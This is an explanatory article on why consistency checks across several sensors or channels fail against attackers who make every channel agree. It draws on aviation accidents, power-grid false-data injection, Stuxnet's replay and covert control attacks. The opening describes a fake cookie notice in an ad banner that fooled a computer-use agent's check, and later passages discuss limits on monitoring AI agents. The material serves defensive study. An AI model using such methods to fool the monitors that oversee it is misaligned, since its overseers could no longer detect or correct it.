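# Robustness of multi-sensor consistency checks against adversaries who make all channels agree

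## What a consistency check is and what it assumes

Engineers protect many systems against false information by comparing several sources and acting only on what they agree about. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) defeated such a check in a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by looking at a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertising banner. The check compared the screenshot with the page code, a structured description of the page that the agent can also read. In banners built with HTML5, the page code described a cookie notice too, so the two sources matched and the attack succeeded.

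### Channels, fusion and voting

A channel is one source of information, such as a sensor, a data feed, a screenshot, or a person's report. Sensor fusion combines readings from several channels into one estimate of the state of the world. A consistency check accepts the readings if they fit together and raises an alarm if they do not. Systems often do both, because fusion requires choosing which readings to leave out.

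A ground vehicle can get its speed from GPS, from encoders on its wheels and from an inertial unit. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017), Park, Ivanov and colleagues treat each reading as an interval wide enough to contain the true speed as long as the sensor stays within its specified error. They build on Marzullo's 1990 fusion rule. If at most f of n sensors can be wrong, the fused estimate is the smallest interval containing every point that lies in at least n − f of the individual intervals. For example, if GPS gives 9.8 to 10.4 metres per second, the wheels 10.0 to 10.6 and the inertial unit 13.0 to 14.0, and at most one sensor can be faulty, the estimate is 10.0 to 10.4. Only those values lie in at least two intervals, so the estimate excludes the inertial reading.

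Designers use these checks to catch both faults, such as a damaged part or a GPS receiver in a tunnel, and attackers, who send false readings on purpose. The same comparison is used for both, but it relies on assumptions about how readings go wrong that fit faults far better than attacks.

Comparing two channels can show that something is wrong but not which channel to believe, so the system needs a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson described two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, any difference between the outputs of two programs turned the signals red.

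A third channel makes a majority vote possible, in which the system accepts the two channels that agree and ignores the other. Aircraft have long used this method. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) describes civil aircraft with three parallel computing lanes and military aircraft with four, in which each lane monitors the others. When one lane fails, the system shuts it down and continues with the rest. Even with ordinary breakdowns, three-way monitoring can handle only a single fault among the redundant sensors, so *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) adds other flight measurements to find several faults at once.

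### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of three sensors gives a wrong reading once in 100 readings, and the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sensor does not change the chance of an error in another. The chance that all three are wrong together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Two or more will be wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. Even then, the check usually detects the problem, because sensors that fail for unrelated reasons seldom produce the same wrong value, so the vote finds no majority and raises an alarm.

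Now suppose 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a power surge or a batch of bad parts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and the 5% the beta factor. The probability that all three sensors are wrong together is then about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is 500 times the earlier figure. Independent failures add less than one in a million.

Buying more hardware does little to prevent shared failures. A fourth sensor cuts the chance that all the sensors fail independently to one in 100 million, but leaves the chance of a shared failure at 5 in 10,000. Sensors ten times as reliable would cut the first chance a thousandfold and the second only tenfold. The 5% beta factor used here is an illustration. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors from operational experience, as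 part of a research project for the petroleum industry.

A shared cause also weakens the other protection, which is that wrong readings tend to scatter. Channels that fail for the same reason often fail in the same way, so their wrong readings agree.

### Flight 888T

This happened on 27 November 2008 to XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010) is the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) reproduces the report's chronology and findings at length.

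The A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, and the flight computers normally intervene before that point. Three days before one flight, workers rinsed dust off an A320's fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. At 32,000 feet the water froze, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible values for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

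About forty minutes later, at about 3,000 feet, the captain deliberately slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its stall protection. The protection did not activate because the two frozen sensors had disabled it. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the investigators concluded from this that sensor 3 was still working. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already driven the tailplane to its nose-up limit, and the crew lost control. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

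The ice was one of several causes. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two BEA investigators, describes a combination of failures that included an improvised test and a crew not specifically trained for such a flight. The Airbus manual used as the model for the test specifies an altitude of 14,000 feet.

A later event on a sister model shows most clearly how two bad sensors can cause a good one to be rejected. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German investigation bureau, gives the manufacturer's description of the rule for rejecting sensors. The flight computers compare each sensor's value with the mean of all three and reject any that differs from it by more than a threshold. If sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two in later calculations.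 On this flight, the computers rejected sensor 3, which was the only one working correctly.

Unlike the A320's protection, the A321's acted when it should not have, pushing the nose down until the aircraft was losing 4,000 feet a minute. The crew stopped the descent but had to keep pulling on the sidestick. Meanwhile, the maintenance display showed a failure message for the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the three values and, if necessary, switching off the unit that sensor 3 fed. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. The two agreeing sensors had misled the crew and technicians as well as the computers, and the technicians began to suspect that these sensors were the frozen ones only after studying the values. The crew then switched off the second unit, which shut down the protection, and later landed safely. The US Department of Transportation has published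 a rule requiring A320-family aircraft to carry flight computers that better monitor for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

Flight 888T did have one channel that disagreed. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned since. The frozen angle-of-attack sensors made the two estimates diverge, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the gross weight, which the crew missed. The second estimate did not use those sensors, so the ice could not make it agree with the first.

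### Programs written apart

Software doesn't have physical faults such as frozen vanes, and for a time engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs every version on the same input and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions' failures are independent.

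For Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students in advanced classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, test them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared every result with that of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million.

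Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Knight and Leveson calculated that this was 100.51 standard deviations from what independence predicts, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. That figure implies that independent programs would have failed together on about 126 cases, a tenth of the number observed.

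A single pair of versions can fail together far more often than the average pair. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they should have coincided about twice in a million cases, but they coincided 325 times. Version 20 also failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

The programmers made mistakes in the same places without copying from each other. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory,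 wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

The experiment has limits, some of which Knight and Leveson pointed out themselves. It used one problem, and no program was longer than 1,004 lines. It also counted failures on the same input even when the wrong answers differed, so in some of the 1,255 cases a voter would have found no majority rather than a false one. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, only that it may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that critics had misstated what the two researchers did. Butler and Finelli, writing from NASA, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify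 assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for it to be treated as an axiom.

Interest in the method has returned now that language models write code cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from a single specification. If one model writes them all, the model itself could be the shared cause.

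### From faults to attackers

In fault detection, an engineer who knows how a sensor's noise is distributed, or how often the sensor fails, can use those statistics to set an alarm. Park and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit wrong assumptions about these statistics, which is why research on attack detection mostly uses worst-case analysis.

Their own scheme shows how an attacker can exploit the allowance that any practical system makes for faults. They give each sensor an error bound and limit how many bad readings it may produce in any window of a given length, because a brief lapse is normal and doesn't justify discarding the sensor. An attacker who stays within the limit looks like an ordinary glitch and escapes detection, but does less harm. One who exceeds it can do more damage, but the false readings will keep conflicting with those of other sensors, and if two readings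 are too far apart, at least one must be wrong. Detecting the attack through these conflicts requires at least one sensor that still reads correctly.

In the three-sensor calculation, 5% was the share of failures that happened to have a common cause. That figure does not predict how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker looks for a common cause and can use it every time after finding one within reach. In the fake cookie notice example, the common cause was the advert, which supplied both the picture in the screenshot and the text in the page code.

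To go undetected, accidental faults must also produce wrong values that happen to agree. The ice on flight 888T could have stopped the two vanes at angles far enough apart to set off an alarm. An attacker who can set the readings would choose values that match. In a coordinated attack, the attacker sets all of the readings so that every channel fits a single false state.

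## Why agreement cannot reveal an attacker who controls every channel

A consistency check works only from the readings that reach it. If an attacker can supply exactly the readings that an honest system would give in some other state, the check has no grounds for an alarm. The argument has three premises:

1. A usable check accepts the readings that an honest system gives in any state that can occur.
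2. The attacker can write every channel.
3. The attacker knows what the channels would show in a chosen false state.

The attacker picks a state that could occur but has not, works out what each channel would show in it, and writes those readings. The check would accept these readings if the system were really in that state, so it also accepts them from the attacker. This is true however the check compares the channels.

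### What it takes to deny a premise

A designer could build a check that rejects some possible states. For example, an alarm that sounds whenever a tank reads more than 95% full would stop an attacker from faking a full tank. But it would also sound whenever the tank really was full, and sensors are often there to report such rare, dangerous states. Many attackers instead want to fake normal conditions, which any usable check must accept.

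Earlier readings limit which false readings an attacker can use. A car that was at one junction a second ago cannot now be a mile away, so a check can reject a sudden jump, but it cannot reject a false path that starts at the car's true position and drifts off at a normal speed. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in anomaly detectors that learn from unattacked data which sequences of readings are valid. An attacker who replaces one valid trajectory with another passes the test, and the error can be as large as the greatest distance between any two valid trajectories. Fang and colleagues add a check that uses a model to predict what an unattacked sensor would measure on the object's actual path. The prediction needs some information about that path, and if the attacker also supplied that information, the prediction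 will follow the false path.

Another way to detect the attack is to use a channel that the attacker cannot alter and that would read differently in the true and false states. On flight 888T, the weight estimate based on fuel burned was such a channel, because the ice could not affect it. Channels that would read the same in both states cannot help detect the attack, so the "every channel" that an attacker must control may be only a small part of a large system.

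The remaining option is to make honest readings contain something the attacker cannot predict, such as a cryptographic signature or the response to a random challenge. Complexity alone protects less well, because an attacker who does not understand a system may still be able to record and replay its readings.

### False data in a power grid

The argument takes an exact form when the readings depend on the state through a linear equation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked this out for electricity networks. A grid's control centre collects readings from many meters and uses them to estimate a smaller number of unknowns, usually the voltage angles at the network's junctions. Engineers sometimes use the approximation

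y = Hx + e

Here y is the list of m meter readings, the state x is the list of n unknowns, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table with m rows and n columns that gives the error-free readings for any state. The network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The control centre uses least squares to find the state x̂ that best fits the readings. The residual, y − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those that x̂ would produce. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

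Suppose an attacker chooses a false change c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings y. The best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is (y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂, the same as the old one. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, but the estimate is wrong by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes.

Three sensors that measure a single quantity are the simplest case. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average. Readings of 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 average 10.0 and leave gaps of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, whose squares add up to 0.02. If an attacker adds 5 to all three readings, the average rises to 15.0, but the gaps and the squared residual don't change. If the attacker adds 5 only to the first two, the average is about 13.33 and the squared residual rises to about 16.7. For sensors with a typical error of 0.1, a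 threshold of about 0.09 would give one false alarm in 100 honest sets of readings.

The false readings equal H(x + c) + e, where e is the meters' own errors, so they are exactly what untampered meters would have reported in the state x + c. The attacker does not have to invent any noise or even read the meters.

Liu and colleagues point out that the methods power engineers already had for handling correlated bad readings all test the size of the residual, so they never detect this attack. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to alter only 10 meters to put a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen unknown.

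A real attack would be harder. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear equation also becomes inaccurate for large grids. In a nonlinear system the attacker can still shift the readings to fit a false state, but the size of the shift depends on the true state, so the attacker has to know that too.

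### The errors that no detector can avoid

Many forgeries are imperfect, and statistics sets a limit on how well any detector can do against them. Let P be the probability distribution of honest readings in the state that the attacker imitates, and Q the distribution of the forged readings. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the detector raises an alarm on readings drawn from P. The missed-attack rate is the probability that it stays silent on readings drawn from Q. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of possible readings. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no reading could come from both. For every detector,

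false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

To prove this, let A be the set of readings on which a detector raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its missed-attack rate is 1 − Q(A), so the two add up to 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). TV(P, Q) is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A, so the sum is at least 1 − TV(P, Q). Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Le Cam's Method*, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, show that the test with the smallest sum raises an alarm whenever the readings are more likely under Q than under P. Its two error rates add up to exactly 1 − TV(P, Q).

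Suppose a check records only whether three sensors are close together, somewhat apart or far apart. Honest readings fall into these classes 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and a careless attacker's forgeries 80%, 15% and 5%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.10, so the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 90%. An alarm that sounds only when the sensors are far apart goes off for 1% of honest readings and misses 95% of attacks. An alarm that sounds whenever they are not close together goes off for 10% of honest readings and misses 80% of attacks, which reaches the 90% minimum.

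A careful attacker would match the honest percentages. The distance is then zero, and the alarm for sensors that are far apart catches 1% of attacks, the same as its false alarm rate on honest readings. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks that deliberately match the usual alarm rate, because an operator who is used to a few false alarms might become suspicious if they stopped. These attacks require perfect knowledge of the system and the detector.

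Designers cannot simply accept more false alarms to catch more attacks, because attacks are rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an example from the detection of AI-written essays. If only 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that flags 95% of those and 5% of the human-written ones will flag 95 essays correctly and 495 wrongly, so most of its alarms will be false.

Waiting for more readings helps against an imperfect forgery. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) measures stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, averaged over time. If this is ε per reading, the false-alarm rate of any detector that catches a fixed share of attacks falls no faster than about e^(−εk) after k readings. With ε at 0.001 and one reading a second, the rate takes roughly two hours to reach one in a thousand. If the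 forgery is perfect, ε is zero and more readings don't help.

An alarm that goes off whenever the readings match a rare state will catch a forgery of that state, but it will also go off every time the state really occurs. The bound can seem easier to escape if P describes the system's whole working life instead of the imitated state, because the forgery then looks very different from the usual readings and the alarm has few false alarms on average.

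### Forging a whole history

Physical systems change in regular ways, so a consistency check can also compare readings over time. If a tank fills faster than the flow into it allows, something is wrong, even if all the gauges agree at every moment. To pass such a check, an attacker has to forge a whole sequence of readings, and the simplest way is to replay real readings recorded earlier.

An early version of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, replayed recorded readings of normal operation while it tried to damage the plant's centrifuges. The centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the malware closed valves to raise the gas pressure. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of the code by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, reports that the malware ran inside the plant's industrial controllers and first waited for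 the process to settle, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs and outputs, one second apart, and replayed them during the attack. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the recording ran in a loop, so both the operators' screens and any automatic alarms showed normal operation.

The recording was not enough by itself, because each stage of a cascade had a separate pressure controller that would have opened an exhaust valve as the pressure rose. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal. The malware also had to falsify the sensors where gas entered and left the cascade, because the blocked flow would have triggered an alarm there.

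Langner attributes the replay to Stuxnet's earlier attack, though many accounts attribute it to the better-known later one, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. The later attack instead suspended the plant's own control code, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. It also left one channel, sound, untouched, so workers in the hall could have heard the centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 if they had taken off their protective headsets.

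It is unclear how well the replay worked. McDonald and colleagues take the later change of strategy as a sign that the early version did not fully achieve its makers' goals. The code proves that someone built such an attack for a real plant, but not that the attack fooled the operators.

A recording does not respond to anything the operators do, so an attacker has good reason to wait for a steady state. Any 21 seconds of the loop look like honest operation, noise included, but over several minutes the same noise recurs exactly, which would almost never happen with noisy sensors. The total variation distance between replayed and honest readings is therefore close to 0 for a detector that looks at a few seconds and close to 1 for one that looks at several minutes.

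The covert attack in Smith (2011), *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, avoids both weaknesses by calculating the false measurements instead of using recorded ones. The attacker sits between a controller and a physical process and can alter both the outgoing commands and the returning measurements. If the controller sends a command u and the attacker adds v, a linear process G responds with Gu + Gv. The attacker uses a model of the process to calculate Gv and subtracts it from the measurements. The controller then receives Gu, together with the real noise and disturbances, just as it would without the attack.

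Smith simulated the attack on an irrigation system with two canals and two sluice gates. After 50 minutes, the attacker began holding the first canal 0.1 metres below the controller's target. At 300 minutes, the controller raised its target from 0.64 to 0.94 metres. Its measurements showed the water rising to 0.94 metres, but the actual level settled at 0.84. The largest trace of the attack was a 0.03-metre deviation in the second canal's measured level, which began with the attack and lasted ten minutes. The simulation had no sensor noise, and Smith expects that noise and small disturbances would hide the deviation in practice. The attacker does not need to know how the controller works, and the attacker's model of the canal system can be slightly wrong, as long as the error stays within the margin that the controller's design allows for.

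*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) covers replay and covert attacks in a general theory of linear systems. It calls an attack undetectable if the system could produce the same output in normal operation. A monitor that only compares readings taken at the same moment cannot detect any attack that changes just the physical process. It is much harder to fool a monitor that models how the process evolves, because the false readings must fit those dynamics at every instant.

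A monitor can also inject a test signal that the attacker does not know. This exposes a replay, because the recording does not respond to the signal. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals do not help detect the worst-case attack. In a linear system, the response to the signal is added to everything else, so the attacker can let the response through without knowing the signal, as Smith's attacker does.

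These proofs assume a very strong attacker. In Pasqualetti and colleagues' theory, the attacker knows the system's equations and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) review two decades of such work in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*. They defend full knowledge as a worst-case benchmark but accept that real attackers may know little or nothing. Much of the research they review also assumes that the attacker can alter either the sensors or the commands but not both, which rules out covert attacks.

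An attacker can learn some of what they are missing by listening. In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who starts with only the intercepted commands and measurements. In their simulation of an electric motor, this attacker learned enough to steer the motor along a chosen path without triggering an alarm. They prove that the first and last of the attack's three phases stay hidden, but they have only numerical evidence for the middle phase.

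An attacker can leave traces while learning how a process behaves. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) examines whether a defender could notice an attacker building a model of the process over an industrial network with strict timing. When routine setting changes already disturb the process, the attacker can learn by watching alone and stay hidden. The same research group had earlier designed covert attacks on a water-treatment testbed and detected them, so an attack that is undetectable in theory can be detectable on real equipment.

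The attack can also work on nonlinear systems. *An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) extends the definition of a covert attack to such systems and gives an example that a standard residual test failed to detect.

### More channels and better detectors

Adding more sensors of the same kind makes the attack harder if the attacker has to tamper with each one separately, but it makes no difference if all the readings pass through one component that the attacker controls. With thirty thermometers instead of three, the attacker adds 5 to all thirty readings, and the residual still does not change. At Natanz, a single controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

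Statistically, extra channels give the detector a longer observation. Schnell points out that longer texts cannot make the best possible classifier worse but need not make it better, and the same applies to extra channels. If the forged readings have the same distribution as honest ones across all thirty thermometers, the total variation distance is zero, as it was for three.

A better detector has the same limit. Anand and colleagues list six tests that engineers apply to the residual, including running sums, moving averages and comparisons with a record of normal residuals. These tests detect different kinds of change in the residual, but a perfect coordinated attack does not change it. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made images and video, proves that transforming an observation cannot lower the smallest achievable error, so more processing does not help.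 Reference records don't remove the limit either, according to *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which applies the total variation bound to the monitoring of AI agents, because the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including those records. Better algorithms are still useful against imperfect forgeries because they can bring a real detector closer to the bound.

Greater intelligence cannot overcome this limit, whether the readings go to a person or an AI system. In the "brain in a vat" thought experiment, which Hilary Putnam put in its modern form in 1981, a computer feeds a brain plausible sensory signals, and the brain may be unable to tell that it is in a vat. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) formalizes this problem. It defines an agent's interface as the probabilities of all the outcomes it could observe, given every sequence of actions it could take. If two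 worlds have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart from the inside, however capable it is. Rosas and colleagues want to use this to test AI agents in simulated worlds before release, since a simulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect the interface. To have the same interface as the real world, a simulation must respond correctly to everything the agent might do. Smith's calculated forgery can do this, but Stuxnet's 21-second loop could not.

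## How much agreement proves when only some channels may be false

Many attackers can reach only some of a system's channels. The uncompromised channels limit what these attackers can make the system accept, and engineers have worked out how many uncompromised channels each kind of protection needs.

### Outvoting false readings

Suppose n sensors measure the same quantity and f of them are false. If n is at least 2f + 1, the median, or middle reading, lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. With five sensors, at most two readings can lie above the median and at most two below it, so if two sensors are false, the three honest readings cannot all be on one side. Readings of 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 50 and 50 have a median of 10.1, though their average is 26. With a third false sensor, the readings might be 9.9, 10.0, 50, 50 and 50, which have a median of 50.

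A median uses only the middle of the data, so a designer may prefer to find the uncompromised sensors and combine their readings. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) starts with three sensors, one of which an attacker may control. Without noise, the two uncompromised sensors agree exactly and form a majority, but noise makes even their readings differ. The method therefore estimates the state from each pair of sensors over a long period, and accepts a pair if its readings differ from the estimate by no more than ordinary noise would explain.

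The accepted pair may still include the false sensor, but it also includes at least one honest sensor. The estimate has to fit the honest sensor's readings too, so the attacker cannot push it far. Mishra and colleagues prove that over a long enough period the average error comes arbitrarily close to the best that even someone who knew which sensors were false could guarantee. They assume the attacker knows the system and the noise statistics but cannot predict the honest sensors' future noise.

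These counts assume that every part of the system receives the same readings, but a faulty component may send different values to different computers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared the computers to Byzantine generals, some of them traitors. If messages are unsigned, the honest computers are guaranteed to agree on a value only when n is at least 3f + 1, where n is the total number of computers, including the sender, and f is the number of faulty ones.

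Three computers can't reliably agree on a value if one of them may be lying. Suppose A sends a value to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received "open", but C reports "closed". B can't tell whether C is lying or A sent two different values. If C is lying, B should trust A and choose "open". But if A is lying, C faces the same conflict and, by the same rule, chooses "closed", so the two honest computers act on different values.

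A fourth computer solves the problem. B, C and D each take the majority of the value A sent them and the two values the others report receiving. If A is honest and one of the others lies, each honest receiver still has two correct values out of three. If A lies, B, C and D are all honest, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result.

Signatures relax the requirement because C can no longer invent a message from A. If B sees two different values with A's signature, A is lying. If messages arrive on time, the honest computers can then agree no matter how many of the others lie. But agreement only means that they all use the same value. If A is a thermometer that sends everyone the same false temperature, they will all use it, with or without signatures.

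### Sensors that measure different things

When sensors measure different quantities, how much their agreement proves depends on what they measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a car moving at constant speed along a straight road has three position sensors and two speed sensors. Its speed can be calculated from successive position readings, but speed readings alone aren't enough to find its position. Control engineers call a state observable if the readings over time are enough to determine it. Here the state is the car's position and speed together, so it is observable only with at least one position sensor.

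*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition for linear systems without noise. An estimator can recover the true state despite any q false sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. The car can therefore tolerate one false sensor, because removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, but not two, because removing four could take away all three position sensors. Five sensors measuring the same quantity would have tolerated two false ones.

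The number is 2q because a second, equally small attack could explain the same readings. Suppose the car had only two position sensors, and one always placed it 100 metres ahead of the other. Either sensor could be false, and the readings would be the same in both cases. In general, if two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker who controls q of those sensors in one state can produce the same readings as an attacker who controls the other q in the other state.

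Detecting an attack requires fewer honest sensors than correcting it. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, show that a system can detect q false sensors if the state stays observable after the removal of any q. The remaining sensors then determine the state, so the attacker cannot make all the readings fit a different one. The same system can therefore detect twice as many false sensors as it can correct. The car can detect two false position sensors because the third will disagree with them. If all three report the same constant shift, the two honest speed sensors cannot reveal it, because their readings would be the same at the true and false positions. Noise can hide a small attack even when enough sensors are honest, but Lee and colleagues calculate a limit on the error that such an attack can cause.

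The same requirement appears in *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) for a class of nonlinear systems. With fewer honest sensors, an attacker could shift the estimate without changing the residual, as in the power grid.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that no linear system can correct false readings from half or more of its sensors, and that almost all linear systems can correct any number below half. The car is an exception because its speed sensors carry no information about position. They would if a trusted onboard controller made the car speed up or slow down according to its position. Fawzi and colleagues prove that such a controller can often raise the number of correctable sensors to the maximum without making the system less stable.

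Their ideal estimator recovers the state by looking for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows, so they propose a faster method that may correct for fewer false sensors.

### Intervals and the order of reports

*Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2014) gives limits on the width of the interval produced by Marzullo's fusion rule when at most f of n sensors are false. If f is less than a third of n, the fused interval is no wider than the widest interval from an honest sensor. If f is less than half of n, it is no wider than the widest interval from any sensor, including the false ones. If f is half of n or more, the attacker can make it as wide as they like.

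The first two limits follow from counting overlaps. Each end of the fused interval lies in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals, so at least n − 2f intervals contain both ends. If f is less than a third of n, then n − 2f is more than f, so at least one of them must be honest. If f is between a third and a half of n, at least one interval still contains both ends, but it may be false. Once f reaches half of n, the false intervals alone can supply the n − f overlaps, wherever the attacker puts them.

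The damage an attacker can do within these limits depends on what they know. Ivanov and colleagues study an attacker who tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible without being caught. A wide interval leaves the controller unsure of the true value. The system discards any interval that doesn't touch the fused one. On many vehicles, all sensors send their readings over a shared line, so an attacker whose false sensor reports late can see the other readings first.

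Suppose a vehicle's true speed is 10.0 mph, its GPS gives 9.1 to 10.1, its camera gives 9.9 to 11.9, and its wheel sensor is accurate to within 0.1. If at most one sensor can be false and the wheel sensor honestly reports 9.9 to 10.1, the fused interval is also 9.9 to 10.1. An attacker who controls the wheel sensor and has seen the other two readings can report 11.7 to 11.9. This overlaps the camera's interval, so the fused interval stretches from 9.9 to 11.9 and the system raises no alarm. If the wheel sensor has to report first, the attacker doesn't know where the other intervals will fall and can be sure of touching the fused interval only by reporting the honest reading.

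Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend that the most precise sensors report first. They simulated three robot vehicles driving in a line at 10 mph, each with four speed sensors, and allowed at most one sensor to be under attack at a time. When the least precise sensors reported first, the fused interval extended above 10.5 mph in 17.42% of runs and below 9.5 mph in 17.65%. In random order, each happened in just under 6% of runs. When the most precise sensors reported first, neither happened. In their simulations, this order was never worse on average than the reverse, though it is not the best for every possible set of readings. They also suggest that any sensor known to be hard to attack should report last, so that the attacker cannot see its reading.

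### Where the number f comes from

All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the maximum number of sensors that may be false. Fawzi and colleagues allow false readings to take any value, and assume only that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors and that these stay the same over time. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), which detects attacks on readings while they remain encrypted, also assumes a limited number of false sensors, along with enough spare ones, and describes this as common in the field.

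For ordinary faults, a designer can estimate such numbers from experience. Park and colleagues drove a robot vehicle and used its recorded errors to estimate how many bad readings to expect from each sensor. But a test drive can't show how many sensors an attacker will reach, because that depends on how the sensors are built and connected. For example, one transmitter imitating the satellites can deceive three GPS receivers at once. A vote among these receivers and two wheel sensors would then have three false channels, when the designer may have planned for only one.

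If more than f sensors are false, the protection can help the attacker. When three of five sensors report the same false value, the explanation with the fewest false sensors is that the other two are false. An estimator that follows Fawzi and colleagues' rule would then discard the two correct sensors, just as the A321's computers rejected the only working angle-of-attack sensor.

### What agreeing witnesses prove

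Someone unsure about f can treat agreement as evidence and calculate how probable it makes the reported event. Suppose the event has a 1% chance of happening, and each sensor reports it 90% of the time when it happens and 10% of the time when it does not. A report is then nine times as likely if the event is real, so each independent report multiplies the odds by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99, and three reports raise them to 729 to 99, a probability of 88%. Ten reports make the event almost certain.

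Philosophers have long discussed the same effect among human witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone proves little, but their agreement makes the story very probable, because mistaken witnesses would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Lewis used the example to argue that individually doubtful memories can support one another.

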